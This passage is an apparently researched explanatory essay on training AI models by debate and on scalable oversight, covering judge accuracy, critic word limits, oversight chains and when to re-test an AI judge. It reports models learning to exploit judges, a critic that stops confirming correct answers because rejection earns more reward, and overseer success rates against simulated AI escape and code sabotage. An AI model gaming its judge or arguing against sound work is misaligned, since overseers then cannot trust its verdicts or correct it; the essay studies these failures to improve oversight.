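| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Held |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

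Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics somewhat overstate its certainty because the analysis treats several attempts at one problem as independent. The comparison also rests on three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with true answers.

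The stability matters more than the two points because finding the peak requires true answers, which a ministry training a system on economics would not have. The ministry would have to stop training at an arbitrary time, and without a critic it could stop well past the peak.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Accuracy declined faster, but giving Alice a rebuttal slowed the decline and brought accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a single criticism. When Elasky and colleagues tested finished models, rebuttals made no measurable difference, so they may help mainly during training and when judges can't work out the answer themselves.

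Skill at persuading the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics did, which should worry anyone using a trained system outside the subject it was trained on. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If that is true beyond mathematics, a model could bring habits of persuasion to the official's report even though nobody had trained it on economics.

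### Holding back the critic

These results depended on a limit on the length of Bob's criticisms, which the team set at 50, 100 or 150 words. In trial runs without a limit, his criticisms grew longer and he won almost every time, whether or not Alice was right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. According to the paper, debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

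The 150-word limit is a drawback because some real errors take longer to explain. It also didn't make Bob honest. The usual instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely did, because he received more reward when the judge rejected Alice's answer.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this. They plan to keep only Alice's first answer after training, and they compare Bob to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. They would still like his arguments to be better. The official can accept it too if she receives only Alice's answer. If she also reads Bob's criticism, she should know that he would probably have objected even to a sound report.

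Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, Alice's accuracy rose in that experiment too, but Bob learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, and the exploitation worsened over training. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the choice of problems may explain the difference. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of the problems and judge most solutions, and this may be why they restricted its reasoning. The problems used at Google DeepMind left more to learn in both roles. The word limit may matter as much, given what happened in the trial runs without it.

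Alice can improve while the judge gets worse, as the third row of the MCC table shows. There the judge accepts 41 per cent of right answers and 3 per cent of wrong ones, so being right raises Alice's chance of acceptance by 38 percentage points. In the second row the judge accepts 99 per cent of right answers and 70 per cent of wrong ones, so being right raises her chance by only 29 points.

The two kinds of damage therefore affect a presumption of correctness differently. In the third row, 97 per cent of accepted answers are right, but so are 59 per cent of rejected answers. A ministry could presume that judge's approvals correct but should ignore its rejections. In the second row, only 77 per cent of accepted answers are right.

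Debate's effect on the model also has limits that better rules may not remove. When Kenton and colleagues trained Bob separately with true answers, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When they instead rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's rulings were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was reluctant to change its mind.

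In another test, they instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. They call this a mild test, since training might not so easily correct a model that had learned to deceive. All their results concern problems with a definite final answer, and they expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect on problems without one.

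### Whether the opponent has to train too

In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first debate training that made a judge more accurate. Judges of debates about stories they could not read became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters trained. Training consultants did not produce a similar improvement. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as they had before training, while the consultants mostly repeated themselves.

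The researchers also showed the speeches to a second judge not used in training. Versions of the debater that did well with one judge also did well with the other (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned what worked on one particular judge. However, the debaters had to quote a real text, which limits what a dishonest debater can do.

In 2026, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research organisation, used a substitute for training that needs less computation. They had a model write 50 solutions to a problem and 50 criticisms of each, then selected those that did best with a weaker judge. Choosing from more solutions stood in for training harder, though they have not yet compared the results with real training. On programming problems, selecting by the judge's approval alone produced solutions that the judge accepted more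 often, even though fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic removed this effect. On visual logic puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

Choosing the strongest criticisms instead of ordinary ones made no detectable difference. This seems to conflict with the Google DeepMind experiments, in which critics that did not train alongside Alice did no better than having no critic. But Gould and colleagues used only 28 questions in their main tests, so sampling noise could have hidden a small benefit. Their procedure also treats each question separately, so it can't produce a habit that works on the judge across questions. An opponent that adapts may be needed only against a model that has had time to learn such habits.

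### When the models pull further ahead

So far the judge has been only modestly weaker than the system it judged. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens as the difference grows. They treat oversight as a contest and rate both sides with the Elo system from chess. An overseer with rating E_G succeeds against a system with rating E_H with probability

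1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) ÷ 400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and one rated 400 points lower succeeds about 9 per cent of the time. These ratings measure skill at one contest. Engels and colleagues compare them with a general rating from a website where people vote on which model gave the better reply. In their model, skill at the contest rises with general ability between a floor, below which an AI cannot play, and a ceiling, above which further ability adds nothing.

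"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimated how often the overseer succeeds when the overseen system leads by 400 Elo points in general ability. The success rate was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia (a party game with a hidden culprit), 10.0 per cent for finding sabotage in computer code and 9.4 per cent for a simulated escape by an AI.

Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent is only slightly better than chance, since a judge who tosses a coin would get half of all debates right. It covers about 3 per cent of the distance from guessing to perfection, which is too little to justify presuming that debate's verdicts are correct. A random player almost never wins the other games, so debate comes last on this rough measure, even though its higher success rate makes it look far safer.

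The trend behind the figure is more encouraging for questions about common misconceptions, where more capable judges reached better verdicts and more capable debaters were no better at defeating them. A ministry could therefore gain from improving its judge even as the debaters improve. On another set of questions, though, the judges' ability made little difference.

### Chains of overseers

A ministry might also avoid a large gap in ability by having a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Recursive reward modelling builds up its helpers in a similar way. Engels and colleagues calculate the whole chain's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each step, because one failure breaks the chain.

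The table applies their formula to a gap of 800 points, assuming that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the contest. The first column of results is for rules that give the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent.

| Overseers in the chain | Rules favour the overseer | Rules favour neither side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
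| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Small steps help when the overseer has the advantage at equal ability. Otherwise, each extra step mainly adds another chance to fail. Even when the overseer has that advantage, the best chain fails two times in three. The four success rates above assume the best number of steps for each game, and they generally fall further as the gap in ability widens.

These are extrapolations, since Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, using models that are now old and followed instructions to behave badly. The extrapolations also assume that the steps are independent, but an overseer that inherited a blind spot from the previous one would probably pass it on.

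A judge's accuracy may matter more than how much larger it is than the model it judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics against eight judges, in twelve pairings. Wang counted the training steps until the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers had risen halfway from its initial level to 100%. This took about 26 steps with a judge 6.3 times as large as the model, and about 90 with a judge only 4.9 times as large but better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

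Judges that were more accurate at the start accepted fewer wrong answers by the end. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of its lead over the model, and the judge was smaller than the model in only one of them. So the results don't show what happens when the judge is clearly weaker, as in the official's case.

### An expiry date

Across Wang's pairings, the time to reach that halfway point ranged from about 19 steps to an estimated 192, so no fixed period would suit every judge. It would be safer for the presumption to lapse whenever the system trains further on verdicts or a new model replaces it, and to return only after the judge passes a new test. After further training, the judge's old record no longer reflects the answers it now sees.

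Engels and colleagues give a formula for repeated risks that shows why one test at the start is not enough. If each round of training had an independent 5 per cent chance of invalidating the judge's record, the chance that the record still held would fall below one half after 14 rounds.

The test has to use answers from the newly trained model, because an unchanged judge will do about as well as before on the old model's answers, whatever the new model has learned. The true answers must also stay out of training, as they did in Zhou's experiment. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the judge now accepts 35 per cent of wrong answers instead of 20, auditors would need about 140 wrong answers from before training and 140 from after. If the model answers three-quarters of questions correctly, collecting that many wrong answers takes about 560 questions each time.

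The ministry could keep using verdicts during the test where mistakes would do little harm, but it should wait for the result where a single mistake could be ruinous.

For questions whose correct answers aren't known, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using the verdicts of a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, in their place. This would catch some exploitation, but Zhou found that larger judges can also miss mistakes. A judge about three and a half times the size of the trained model accepted 57 per cent of that model's wrong answers before training and 77 per cent afterwards. Reports on questions that have since been settled would make a safer test.

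All the training experiments here used AI judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected people more reliably than it corrected weaker AI models, and they call preventing exploitation of the judge an open challenge. People might resist some habits that fool a small model and fall for others, so a test with an AI judge can't justify renewing the presumption that the official's own verdicts are correct. To renew it, she would have to take the test herself, on the new model's answers.
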